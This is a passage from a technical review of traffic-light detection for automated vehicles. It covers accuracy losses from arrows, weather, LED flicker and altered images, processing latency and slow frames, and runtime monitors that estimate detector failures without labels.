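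The later ATLAS system uses a map to determine which lights are relevant, and its road test went much better. The car drove itself through Karlsruhe for 230 minutes, and the safety driver never had to overrule its response to a light. In the first ten minutes, which the researchers labelled by hand, frame by frame, the system had the right state 99.33 per cent of the time within 120 metres of the lights. Polley and colleagues attribute the errors to the delay after a light changes. From further away, the system briefly misread two lights when a tree branch and a post partly hid them. In both cases only one light governed the turn, so the system had no second light to compare. When a light was visible from far off, the system first read it correctly at an average of 169.5 metres.

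This test used the same car and cameras that had recorded the training images. It shows how well a system can work when its training matches its equipment, but not what happens when the two no longer match.

### Arrows, amber and flashing lights

Arrows can lower accuracy even when the city stays the same. When TLD-READY ignored pictograms and scored only red, amber and green, the mAP50 of YOLOv7 on DriveU rose from 0.59 to 0.74. The higher score also excludes lights that are off, so arrows may not account for the whole gain. On LISA, which also labels some arrows, YOLOv7 rose only from 0.65 to 0.69, and two of the six detectors scored lower. *Sensors and Sensing for Intelligent Vehicles* describes a map-aided system with an F-value, a combination of precision and recall, of 91.8 per cent for traffic lights but only 56.7 per cent for arrow lights. The system could recognise some arrows smaller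 than ten pixels, but arrows that small remain hard to tell apart.

Amber is difficult for simple colour rules because it lies between red and green. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, used such a rule to label traffic lights automatically. The rule counts how many of the bright pixels within a light's outline fall into each range of hue. On its hue scale, red extends up to 25 and yellow begins at 20, so some shades fit both. In a check on 11,318 lights, the rule was highly reliable for red and green, and yellow was the main source of errors.

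The colour that a neural network detects worst depends on the dataset. In the TLD-READY tests on LISA, YOLOv7 had an average precision of 0.88 for plain amber lights, 0.65 for green and 0.54 for red. On the Bosch images, amber was the worst of the three. A developer therefore needs to track red separately, because a gain on amber could offset a loss on red in the average.

Flashing lights add a timing problem, because a sequence of frames that begins or ends near a change of state may contain too little of the flashing pattern. *FlashLightNet*, a network that processes such sequences, had F1 scores (another name for the F-value) of 1.00 for steady red and yellow, 0.98 for green, and 0.92 for both flashing red and flashing yellow.

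### Altered weather, cameras and lamps

Collecting and labelling images of every kind of weather and camera fault takes a lot of work. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters existing labelled images instead. It adds rain, snow, fog or lens flare, and imitates camera faults through overexposure, underexposure and motion blur. It can also swap red and green lights, move a light sideways, add lights, switch a housing between vertical and horizontal, and shrink the scene so that the lights seem further away.

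Each of these 12 alterations comes with a metamorphic relation, a rule on how the output should or should not change when the image changes. Fog does not turn a red light green, so a detector should give the same output with and without it. If the program itself turns a red light green, the detector should report green in the same place. With i for the original image, τ for the alteration and m for the detector, the two rules are:

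weather and camera: m(τ(i)) = m(i)

traffic lights: m(τ(i)) = τ(m(i))

With these rules, the tester doesn't have to label each altered image by hand. Lu and colleagues compare the results using mAP50-95 rather than requiring exact equality, because a rectangle may shift by a pixel. The first rule has a gap, since a detector that misses the same red light in both images still satisfies it.

Four detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD) were trained on 36,265 images from LISA and, separately, 10,300 from Bosch, with a sixth of each dataset kept for testing. Every alteration to the test images lowered every detector's mAP, by an average of 39.8 per cent. YOLOv5's score fell from 0.615 to 0.422 on LISA, and Faster R-CNN's from 0.459 to 0.212. Rotating the traffic-light housings lowered mAP the most, by an average of 63.9 per cent, followed by motion blur at 63.5 per cent and fog at 50.3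 per cent. Shrinking the scene lowered it by only 17.1 per cent.

Lu and colleagues show examples of missed lights, wrong states and car tail lights detected as traffic lights, but they do not count these errors or report how many red lights were detected as green. Each loss in accuracy also depends on how strongly the program altered the images. The blur filter was 15 pixels across, which is wider than many distant lights. The setting for underexposure was much milder than the one for overexposure, so the small losses from underexposure do not prove that dark images are harmless.

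Some of the altered LISA images were not fair tests. Three graduate students checked them and found that, on average, 27.9 per cent of the images for each alteration looked unnatural. Many of the unnatural fog and snow images hid the lights so completely that people could not see them either. The losses were smaller when the unnatural images were excluded. For rain, exposure, blur and shrinking, fewer than 10 per cent looked unnatural, so those results are more credible than the ones for fog or turned housings.

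Retraining recovered most of the loss. When Lu and colleagues added a fifth of the altered training images, one type of alteration at a time, mAP on the altered test images rose by an average of 67.5 per cent, while scores on the original images hardly changed. A YOLOv5 model trained with all 12 alterations reached 0.608 on the altered LISA images, close to the original model's 0.615 on unaltered ones. But the same program, with the same settings, produced the altered images for both training and testing, so learning to cope with its simulated fog may not help much with real fog.

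Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for traffic signs in *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System*. They trained a YOLOv8 model on simulated images of eight signs in normal conditions, then tested it on scenes with bad weather, poor light and tilted signs. Precision fell from 0.99 to 0.58 and recall from 0.99 to 0.56. A second model, whose training images included such conditions, reached 0.975 precision and 0.969 recall on the same test.

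The test contained only four samples of each sign, so a single miss changes overall recall by about three percentage points. The published results also list a higher mAP50-95 (0.40) than mAP50 (0.38) for the first model, which should be impossible because mAP50-95 is the stricter score. At least one of the figures is probably wrong. Traffic lights also differ from signs in that they produce their own light and change what they show. Darkness makes a sign harder to see but can make a lamp stand out.

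### Flicker, dirt, low sun and ageing lamps

LED lamps pulse, so a short exposure can make a lit lamp look dark. *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*, a technical page from the Japanese driving-software developer TIER IV, describes the resulting uncertainty about which colour is lit as a significant obstacle to traffic-light recognition.

If a lamp pulses 100 times a second and is on half the time, each dark phase lasts 5 milliseconds, and a 1-millisecond exposure falls entirely within a dark phase 40 per cent of the time. The dark frames can also come in long runs. At 20 frames per second, the camera takes one image for every five pulses and catches the lamp at the same point of its cycle each time. If the lamp instead pulses 100.1 times a second, that point shifts slowly, and the lamp looks dark for about four seconds out of every ten, which is too long for a vote over nine readings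 to correct.

Faster pulsing helps only if the exposure is long enough. Experts suggest more than 200 pulses a second as a starting point, according to the summary of *stakeholder engagement meeting to discuss the led flicker rate safety issue*, a webinar from ATSSA, an American road-safety trade association. At exactly 200, with the lamp still on half the time, a 1-millisecond exposure would miss the light in 30 per cent of frames. The exposure would have to be at least 2.5 milliseconds to catch some light every time.

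Many cameras also record an image row by row, so different rows catch an LED at different points of its cycle. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes the gaps this leaves in images of the LED speed-limit displays used at road works. A distant traffic light covers only a few rows, so one dark band could hide the whole lamp. *Real-Time Traffic Light Detection with Frequency Patterns Using a High-Speed Camera* uses a camera fast enough to capture the pulsing and find traffic lights from it.

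IEEE (2025), an engineering association, published an image-quality standard for car cameras that covers flicker and flare. The standard includes test methods for cameras, but a developer cannot use a camera's result to determine how many red lights a particular detector will miss. There appears to be no controlled test of how flicker affects a traffic-light detector.

Research on dirty lenses has a similar gap. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) compares how well different methods find dirt in a camera image, which would be useful for a runtime monitor, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a traffic-light detector loses because of the dirt. The paper also reports imprecise labels and data leakage in the WoodScape dataset it used. Leakage means that information from the test images got into the training set, which makes a program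 look more accurate than it is.

The effects of weather on camera images are better understood. According to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), raindrops on the lens blur parts of the image, and snow or ice can block the view completely. Fog lowers contrast, leaves moisture on the lens and creates halos around bright light sources. A traffic light is also a bright source, so fog may blur the edges of the part that shows the colour.

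The direction and height of the sun also matter. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* found that fog density and the sun's height affected object detection more than any other weather factor it tested, but the study was not about traffic lights. *GLARE* (2022) provides images of traffic signs in sun glare because existing public data had too few; the LISA sign dataset, for example, had none.

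Published research also seems to lack tests with dimmed or ageing lamps, although the field record includes a dimmed light in Dallas. Underexposure, as in TigAug, is a poor substitute because it darkens the lamp and its surroundings together, so the lamp still stands out. When a lamp grows weak, its surroundings stay as bright as before and the contrast falls. For new signal designs, the nearest evidence is the large loss from turned housings and TLD-READY's failure on arrows missing from its training images.

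### The same streets years later

All these tests compare two conditions. No published study appears to have followed one unchanged traffic-light detector over months of driving, so there are no measurements of how quickly such a detector gets worse.

The closest evidence comes from a fixed camera high above a city junction. The *Constellation Dataset* (2024) compares two YOLOv8x models, one trained on images from 2019 and 2020 and the other on images from 2023, by testing both on each period. The newer model did significantly better on the 2023 images, and the paper recommends updating the data and the model regularly. But it covers general street scenes, and because it compares only two periods, it can't show whether accuracy fell slowly or dropped suddenly after some change to the street.

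In a direct test of traffic-light detection, researchers would send the same car, with its software unchanged, past the same junctions every month. People would label each signal approach, and the researchers would record how far from the light the first dependable reading came. Comparing the results with those from a freshly cleaned and calibrated camera would help separate changes in the equipment from changes in the street. Existing technology would be enough, but people would have to keep labelling images long after release.

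### From a score to a signal approach

Artificial alterations to images help show what a detector is sensitive to. But natural drift often begins weakly and combines several changes. A slightly hazy lens, for example, may do no harm until low sun shines on it at a junction with an unfamiliar arrow. Adding strong fog to a clean image does not show how often such combinations occur or how quickly they get worse.

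A benchmark score also doesn't measure the failure rate per signal approach, partly because benchmark images are not a fair sample of driving. ATLAS labelled two frames a second, left out many images in which the car stood still, kept every image with an amber light, and selected images on which its own detector had made mistakes. These choices suit training, but they change how often each situation appears.

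Detections are also scored differently from how a car would use them. TLD-READY calculated mAP from every detection with a confidence above 0.001, whereas a car would normally act only on much more confident ones. When an arrow was too small to read, the ATLAS annotators looked it up in later frames or in Google Street View. The detector then loses points for failing to read an arrow that nobody could have read from that distance, even though the car still has time to read it as it comes closer.

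Road tests can measure the relevant rate, failures per approach to a light, but they need many approaches to do so. The ATLAS report gives the length of its drive in minutes but not the number of lights passed. If a car completes n independent approaches without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 faultless approaches, the rate could still be about one in 100. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the car would need about 30,000 faultless approaches, and it would have to repeat them after any change that might have affected the detector.

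## Timing measurements: delay in running systems

A detector can read every frame correctly and still send the result to the car too late. Most accuracy tests can't show this because they set no time limit for processing each image. In deployed vehicles, though, delay is easier to check than accuracy because measuring it doesn't require labeled images.

### Where the time goes

In *COLA*, a study of slow frames in driving software, Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023) divide an automated vehicle's reaction time into three parts:

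reaction time = wait for the next sensor frame + processing time + stalls

If a light turns red just after an exposure, the camera cannot record the change until the next one, which is up to 100 milliseconds later at 10 frames per second. Reading out the image and sending it to the computer takes more time. Processing can then stall because a program is still busy with an earlier frame or runs only at fixed times. In Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the program that merges camera and lidar results runs ten times a second to match the lidar. The cameras deliver 20 to 30 images a second, so their results sometimes wait for the next run.

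The voting delay described earlier depends on the frame rate. With nine equally weighted readings, it lasts four frames, which is 200 milliseconds at 20 frames per second and 400 milliseconds at 10. If an overloaded computer processes only half as many frames per second, the delay doubles.

Passing data between programs can take longer than the calculations. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports timings, in milliseconds, from a full-size automated vehicle running Autoware. The timings exclude image capture and braking.

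| Stage | Mean | Part of the mean spent passing messages | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 91 | 76 | 158 |
| Finding the car's position | 31 | 12 | 91 |
| Perception | 281 | 169 | 521 |
| Planning | 119 | 112 | 267 |
| Total | 522 | 369 | 1,037 |

The 99th percentile is the latency that only one frame in a hundred exceeds. The published total of 1,037 milliseconds is the sum of the 99th percentiles for the four stages. Unlike means, percentiles generally can't be added this way, because the stages are seldom all at their slowest on the same frame. The true figure for the whole system is therefore probably lower. Engineers have to time each frame from start to finish to find it.

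Even a correct end-to-end latency figure may leave out traffic lights. In Apollo, traffic-light recognition runs separately at fixed intervals, and Liu and colleagues report end-to-end latency in *COLA* from the lidar to the controls. That figure could stay the same while traffic-light recognition slowed, so the traffic-light path needs its own measurement.

### Laboratory speed and road speed

Developers often report only how long the neural network takes to run, which can be misleading. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) set a deadline of 1.2 seconds for a driving model to deliver a plan. A model called DriveVA met the deadline when only the network was timed, but its median end-to-end time over 622 plans from four drives was 1.50 seconds. Another model missed the deadline by 4 milliseconds once the test included the time before and after the network. The network's running time can therefore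 rule a model out, but it cannot show that the model is fast enough.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) compares the same traffic-sign system in controlled tests and in a moving car. On a 55-minute drive, each run of detection and tracking took 66 milliseconds instead of 37, and classifying each sign took 35 instead of 22. Throughput fell from 31.6 to 16.2 frames per second, partly because the computer also had to capture and display the images. This was only 8 per cent above the system's target of 15. A vote over nine readings would have taken about 120 milliseconds longer to switch at the lower rate.

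### Why delay grows after release

An update may bring a larger model to cars with old computers. In *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested camera-based detectors of vehicles and other objects on a faster and a slower graphics processor, using scores that account for delay. On the faster processor, BEVFormer scored an mAP of 0.310 and BEVDet scored 0.289. On the slower one, BEVFormer processed only about one frame every three seconds and scored 0.074, while BEVDet scored 0.254. An engineer who tested only on the newer computer would choose BEVFormer, which does far worse in the older cars.

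Busy streets also slow some programs down. In *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2022) compared scenes from cities, residential areas and open roads. Processing time varied with the scene for Faster R-CNN, which first proposes possible objects and then examines each one, but not for YOLOv3, which does everything in one pass. Most of the traffic-light detectors described so far also work in one pass, but the programs that use their results may still slow down. In Apollo, heavy traffic made prediction take 1.5 times as long and planning 1.8 times as long. Delay can therefore grow when an operator expands into a busier district, even if the software stays the same.

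The detector competes with other programs for the same processor. In *DaDe* (2022), one detector took 24, 40 and 63 milliseconds on average under three levels of delay, with maximums of 69, 87 and 121. In Apollo, tasks on the graphics processor queue behind one another, and one data transfer that took 0.5 milliseconds on average took 19 at worst. Reserving a processor core for the detector helps only partly. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), heavy disk and memory use on other cores still delayed a program on a reserved core, but running the whole processing sequence on the graphics processor avoided these delays.

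An accuracy test alone can miss such a slowdown. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes an experiment in which one version of a medical device's program ran on the general-purpose processor and had to answer within 100 milliseconds. Under combined load, about a quarter of its answers were late and the 99th percentile reached 165 milliseconds, but its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The version that ran on the graphics processor stayed at about 11 milliseconds.

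Heat can increase delay because a hot processor lowers its clock speed to prevent damage. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes tests in which variable clock speeds lengthened Autoware's end-to-end latency. Heat was a concern in the stationary tests for *Beyond Benchmarks*, but on the road the car's air conditioning kept the computer cooler. The road test was a single drive of less than an hour, so it does not rule out overheating in a car that has stood in the sun or has a clogged fan.

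The order in which the computer runs its tasks also affects latency. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) changed only the scheduler in a simulated Autoware benchmark and cut the worst-case latency from lidar to collision warning by about 60 per cent. An update could also make the order worse, and the detector would then produce the same outputs on every test image but take longer to deliver them.

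These studies show what can slow a system down, but not how often such delays happen in service. As with accuracy, there appear to be no published measurements of delay over months of driving.

### Streaming accuracy

An ordinary test compares a detector's output with the image it processed. By the time the output is ready, however, the car has moved and the light may have changed. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) introduced a measure that includes this delay, called streaming accuracy. At the time of each new image, the test takes the latest output the program has finished, however old its source image, and compares it with the correct answer for that moment. In symbols, if yᵢ is the correct answer at time tᵢ and ŷ(tᵢ) is the latest output finished before tᵢ, then:

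streaming score = usual accuracy score over all pairs (yᵢ, ŷ(tᵢ))

Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and the detector needs 280 milliseconds to process each one it uses. It starts on an image of a green light at time 0. The light turns red at 50 milliseconds. At 280 milliseconds the detector reports green and starts on the newest image, taken at 200. It reports red at 560 milliseconds, more than half a second after the change. An ordinary test marks both readings as correct. The streaming test checks the output at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds and marks it wrong all five times.

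As the example shows, the delay can be much longer than the detector's running time. Peng and colleagues put the limit on this delay at about twice the running time, because the car keeps using an old result until the next one is ready.

Li and colleagues tested existing detectors on 24 videos of city driving, recorded at 30 frames per second. Traffic lights were one of eight object classes. The scores below use the strict mAP50-95 scale, multiplied by 100.

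| Detector and test | Time per image | Score, all sizes | Score, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, ordinary test | 700 ms | 38.0 | 17.0 |
| Accurate detector, streaming test | 700 ms | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| Fast detector at one-fifth resolution, streaming test | 31 ms | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium detector at half resolution, streaming test | 57 ms | 12.0 | 1.0 |

The fast detector kept up with the camera but did no better than the slow one, and it failed completely on small objects. A detector of intermediate speed did best, and its score rose to 13.0 when the program sometimes waited for a fresh image instead of starting on one that was about to go out of date. Predicting where each object would be by the time the result was ready brought a larger gain, and made a somewhat slower detector, at 93 milliseconds, the best choice with a score of 17.8. The scores are dated because computers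 and detectors are now much faster, but the method still applies.

For traffic lights, this measure is too strict about position. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 40 metres from a light that hangs 4 metres to one side of the camera's line of sight. With the Vitória camera from the earlier tests, the light moves about 7 pixels across the full image in 200 milliseconds, roughly its own width. The old rectangle then hardly overlaps the new position and scores as a miss, even if the light has been red all along and the car has already begun to brake. Prediction can correct the position, but it cannot anticipate when a green light will change. A streaming test for traffic lights should therefore score the state that the planner receives for the car's lane, and report results for the moments after a change separately.

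### How rare slow frames disappear in an average

Suppose a system processes 10 frames per second. Almost every frame takes 50 milliseconds, but one in a thousand takes 500. After an update, the share of frames that take 500 milliseconds rises to one in a hundred.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of slow frames | 0.1% | 1% |
| Mean latency | 50.5 ms | 54.5 ms |
| 95th percentile | 50 ms | 50 ms |
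| 99.5th percentile | 50 ms | 500 ms |
| Chance of a slow frame in a 100-frame approach | 10% | 63% |

The mean rises by only 4 milliseconds, too little to prompt an investigation. The chance in the last row is 1 − (1 − share of slow frames)¹⁰⁰, which assumes slow frames are independent. Most slow frames would do no harm, because the light is not changing at that moment and the car already has a reading. But if a light turns red just before a slow frame, the first red reading can arrive about 600 milliseconds after the change, compared with at most 150 normally.

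Slow frames often cluster, because a crowded junction or a hot processor affects many frames in succession. If 1 per cent of frames are slow but they come in runs of ten, only about 10 per cent of approaches contain any, and each affected approach has nearly ten on average. If they come in runs of a hundred, about 2 per cent of approaches are affected, with some 50 slow frames each. The average latency and the percentiles are the same whether slow frames are scattered or clustered. Counting affected approaches would make the clustered cases look better, although a long run is far more dangerous than a single slow frame.

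The best field evidence that late frames cluster comes from test cars of the driverless-taxi company Pony.ai. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded the timing of every frame over more than 200 hours. Lidar processing was supposed to finish within 100 milliseconds, before the next scan. It overran either on a few isolated frames or on more than 100 frames in a row, which is at least ten seconds. The longest delays tended to come in heavy traffic and near-accidents. These measurements are from a 2019 lidar system, so the lengths of the runs may not apply to cameras today.

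Overruns also accumulate. If the system in the example processes every frame in order, ten frames that take 500 milliseconds each will occupy it for five seconds. Because the camera delivers a new image every tenth of a second, the software is then four seconds behind and needs another four to catch up. If it skips to the newest image each time, its readings are never more than about one second old. Skipping frames is therefore usually safer than queueing them, although it leaves fewer readings for smoothing.

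*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) found that, in simulated driving, a small share of very slow frames in a driving model called UniAD led to dropped frames and worse driving. Two other simulation studies added a constant delay. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car completed at least 92 per cent of its routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but at most 8 per cent with 200. In *SWIFT* (2026), the driving score fell more gradually, from 76 with a delay of 100 milliseconds to 50 with 500 and 11 with a full second. The tolerable delay therefore depends on the system. Both constant-delay tests also delayed the steering, so neither shows how late a car can read a traffic light.

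### A fast weak detector or a slow strong one

For a light that is red throughout the approach, detection range usually matters more than detection speed. If a stronger detector reads the light 20 metres earlier but takes 300 milliseconds longer, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres during the extra delay, leaving a net gain of about 16 metres.

When a nearby light changes, it is large enough in the image for both detectors to read, so the slower one only makes the car travel 4 metres further before detecting the change. In the earlier amber example, the total delay had to stay below 0.69 seconds to avoid a dilemma zone. A 700-millisecond detector would exceed this limit even before smoothing added more delay. A sensible choice is therefore the most accurate model whose slow frames still meet the limit on the oldest computer in the fleet.

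Some systems combine a slow program with a fast one. *SWIFT* updates its full picture of the surroundings in about 940 milliseconds, while a faster program reuses the latest stored version and decides in about 110 milliseconds. For traffic lights, a high-resolution detector could search for distant lights while a small, fast one detected those nearby. The two would compete for the same processor, so the fast one would need priority.

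Another option is to speed up everything except detection. In *COLA*, Liu and colleagues gave Apollo a shortcut for urgent situations, but only in prediction and planning, because a shortcut in perception might miss an important object. Together with better scheduling, this cut average latency from 74 to 52 milliseconds and the worst case from 203 to 124, without changing the detectors.

### What to log

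The most useful figure is the age of a reading when the planner uses it, which is the time of use minus the time of exposure. To calculate it, the software has to attach the capture time to each image and pass it along with every result. The timestamp must mark the moment of exposure. In the tests by He and Shi, the sensor drivers stamped the data just before sending it, so the measurements left out any earlier delay in the camera. The camera and the computer also need synchronised clocks.

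The age of the last reading also shows when a detector has stopped. A crashed detector produces no slow frames, so its latency record shows no problem, but that reading keeps getting older.

The log should include the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of this age and the highest value on each signal approach. An hour at 20 frames per second gives 72,000 frames, of which 72 lie above the 99.9th percentile. That is enough for a rough estimate unless they all come from the same minute. For missed deadlines, the log should record how many frames in a row were late as well as the total, because a hundred isolated late frames need a different response from a hundred in a row.

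Dropped frames need to be counted separately, because latency records can hide them. If the software abandons any frame that takes longer than 200 milliseconds, the recorded latency will never exceed 200 milliseconds, however overloaded the computer becomes. Numbering the images in sequence shows which ones are missing. One widely used method of passing messages lost 2 per cent of camera images on a small computer in a study by He and Shi.

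Tools exist for most of these measurements. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists several that measure latency along a chain of programs. One of them, TILDE, also tracks the age of each message and detects missed deadlines while the car drives. The racing team at the Technical University of Munich continuously monitors its software's running times and end-to-end latency, according to *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025). To trace the cause of a delay, engineers also need a log of the software version, the processor's temperature and load, and the number of objects in the scene.

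Engineers should then compare the figures with those from the release tests, separately for each type of computer. Suppose 5 per cent of a fleet has an older computer on which 1 per cent of frames are slow, and the other cars have no slow frames. Across the fleet, only 0.05 per cent of frames are slow, so even the 99.9th percentile stays normal.

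## Monitor experiments: judging a detector without the right answer

Software can check a slow frame against a clock, but on the road it has no correct answer to compare the detector's reading with. Missed lights are harder to catch than false greens, because a false green produces a rectangle, a state and a confidence score that another program can examine, while a missed light produces no output, just as a street without lights does.

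A runtime monitor estimates whether a detector is working well while the vehicle drives. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) interpret the EU's AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 standard for AI in road vehicles, as explicitly calling for such monitoring. The dilemma-zone monitor described earlier does not assess the detector, because it assumes that the reading is correct. Other monitors look for signs of problems in the detector's network, compare outputs that should agree, or measure how much an image differs from the training images. Most of the experiments involve detecting cars and pedestrians, so their figures are only a rough guide to traffic-light detection.

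### Predicting errors from internal features

A neural network turns an image into feature maps, grids of numbers that each respond to some pattern, and derives its detections from them. These numbers may differ when detection is going badly, even if the detections look normal. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2021) built a monitor on this idea in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*. It takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each feature map in the last layer of the detector's backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. A small classifier then uses these statistics to predict whether the frame's mAP is below a threshold.

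Training the classifier still requires labels. Rahman and colleagues ran the detector on labelled images from outside its training set, calculated each frame's mAP and marked the lowest-scoring frames as failures. Once trained, the monitor needs only the feature maps.

They tested it with detectors of cars and people on two public driving datasets, KITTI and BDD. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad frame a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The table shows the results for the stronger of their two detectors.

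| Detector and monitor trained on | Used on | AUROC | Share of bad frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.846 | 66.0% |
| BDD | BDD | 0.795 | 52.4% |
| KITTI | BDD | 0.825 | 78.7% |
| BDD | KITTI | 0.587 | 81.4% |

On familiar data, the monitor ranked frames fairly well but missed between a third and a half of the bad ones. In the last row, its AUROC was 0.587, which is close to guessing. It flagged 81.4 per cent of the bad frames, but if the curve relating detected failures to false alarms has its usual shape, it must also have flagged at least 64 per cent of the good ones. A monitor can therefore get worse in a new place along with its detector, and a high warning rate can hide this.

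The detector's own confidence was no substitute. On KITTI, its average confidence score had an AUROC of 0.358, which is worse than guessing.

Rahman and colleagues also scored the detector, giving it one point for a correct output, minus half a point for a wrong one and zero when it withheld its output after a warning. The monitor raised the total score in every test. But this scoring does not penalize a withheld output, and a car approaching a junction has to do something even when it has no reading.

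Another weakness is the use of mAP as the target. Keser and Knoll point out that averaging over classes can mask a single missed object. At a junction, that object may be the only red light. Their monitor, LFA, instead predicts whether the detector has missed at least one object in the frame. It combines features from four layers of the backbone, because the signs of an error may appear in the layers that capture fine detail or in the more abstract ones.

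LFA had the highest AUROC of the monitors compared in every case, between 0.72 and 0.91, with two types of detector on KITTI and BDD100K (the full BDD dataset). But the monitor with the highest AUROC is not necessarily the safest. With DETR on KITTI, LFA scored 0.912 but missed 21 per cent of the frames with errors, while an older monitor that used only the last layer scored 0.891 and missed 6 per cent. The miss rates differ because of where each monitor's alarm threshold lies.

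LFA's lowest miss rate was 3.1 per cent, with Faster R-CNN on BDD100K. Its published F1 score in that test implies that about 69 per cent of its warnings were correct. The share could be that high because the detector failed often. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that it missed something in more than half of the frames. A traffic-light detector fit for release should fail far less often, and most of the same monitor's warnings would then be false alarms.

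The newest result is less encouraging. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a lidar detector over short sequences of frames, because problems such as a growing obstruction develop over time. Their monitor summarises each feature map with five statistics and passes four successive summaries to a small network. They tested it on 6,019 frames, and the detector had missed a road user in the corridor ahead in 15.25 per cent of them. Using several frames raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704.

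To detect 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, the best version had to raise an alarm on 75.9 per cent of the frames without a miss, giving about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. An alarm therefore raised the probability of a miss only from 15 to 18 per cent. With a detection target of 50 per cent, the false-alarm rate was still 23.9 per cent. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the monitor should supplement other evidence and not serve as an alarm by itself. The final network takes only 0.16 milliseconds per prediction, so it would hardly add to the delays described in the previous section.

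Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, work with traffic signs, which are closer to traffic lights. They add haze and blur of varying strength to clear images, measure the sign classifier's accuracy at each combination of strengths, and give all the images in that combination the same safety level, based on that accuracy. In their example, accuracy above 70 per cent means normal driving, 40 to 70 per cent means a lower top speed, and below 40 per cent means the car should stop or hand over to a person. They then train a second network to assign these levels to new camera images.

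This monitor estimates the classifier's average performance in such conditions, not whether an individual reading is correct. That suits a slowly clouding lens, but it would probably not help with an unknown arrow in a clear image, because the training procedure would have assigned clear images to the safest level.

A fleet operator may care less about single frames than about whether images have become harder for the detector since last month. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) estimates a detector's score on a whole set of unlabelled images from its boxes and confidence scores, and uses images artificially corrupted to varying degrees as a benchmark. Averaging over many images removes much of the random error in single predictions, but not a shared bias, such as high confidence in a lamp design the detector consistently misreads.

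### Comparing modules, sensors and moments

If two programs give conflicting descriptions of the same scene, at least one of them is wrong, and no label is needed to know that. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, organised such comparisons into a diagnostic graph, which links each part of the perception system to its outputs, the ways it can fail and the tests that would reveal each failure.

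They applied it to obstacle detection in Baidu's Apollo, which combines camera, lidar and radar. The outputs of the three sensors and of the program that merges them form six pairs, and each pair has three tests, for a total of 18. The first test compares the number of obstacles in the area that both outputs cover, the second checks whether matched obstacles lie within 2.5 metres of each other, and the third compares the classes of matched obstacles.

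A failed test does not identify the faulty part. If the camera and lidar disagree, either could be wrong. But if the camera also disagrees with the radar while the lidar and radar agree, the camera is more likely to be at fault. Antonante and colleagues compared several ways of identifying faults from test results, including a search for the smallest set of faults that explains the results, a probabilistic model and neural networks that operate on the graph.

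A driving-simulator experiment produced 1,650 sets of test results, of which 165 were kept for the final test. The probabilistic model classified 93.3 per cent of the possible faults correctly, compared with 84.9 per cent for a simple rule that marked everything involved in a failed test as faulty. For the easier task of detecting that something was wrong, the rule was more accurate, at 89 per cent against the model's 77. The model sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm when there was a real fault. An operator could therefore use the rule to raise alarms and the model to trace their causes.

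The monitor's alarm can stop when the sensors fail together, as it did in another simulated scene, where a deer crosses the road. At first the radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. Neither the lidar nor the camera detected it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped, although the deer was still on the road. The alarm resumed when the radar detected the deer again.

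Antonante and colleagues also calculated how many simultaneous faults their tests can identify with certainty. The number is five if a test always fails when any output it compares is faulty. It falls to three if a test may pass when everything it compares is faulty, as with the deer. Under a still weaker assumption, there is no guarantee.

Later work has extended the approach. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) require a camera and a lidar to agree on every object within a zone around the car. The size of the zone depends on the car's speed and steering. They tested this on a model car in a laboratory and evaluated it qualitatively, so there are no error rates to compare. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts the outputs each possible fault would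 produce, and uses the robot's movements to make the faults easier to tell apart.

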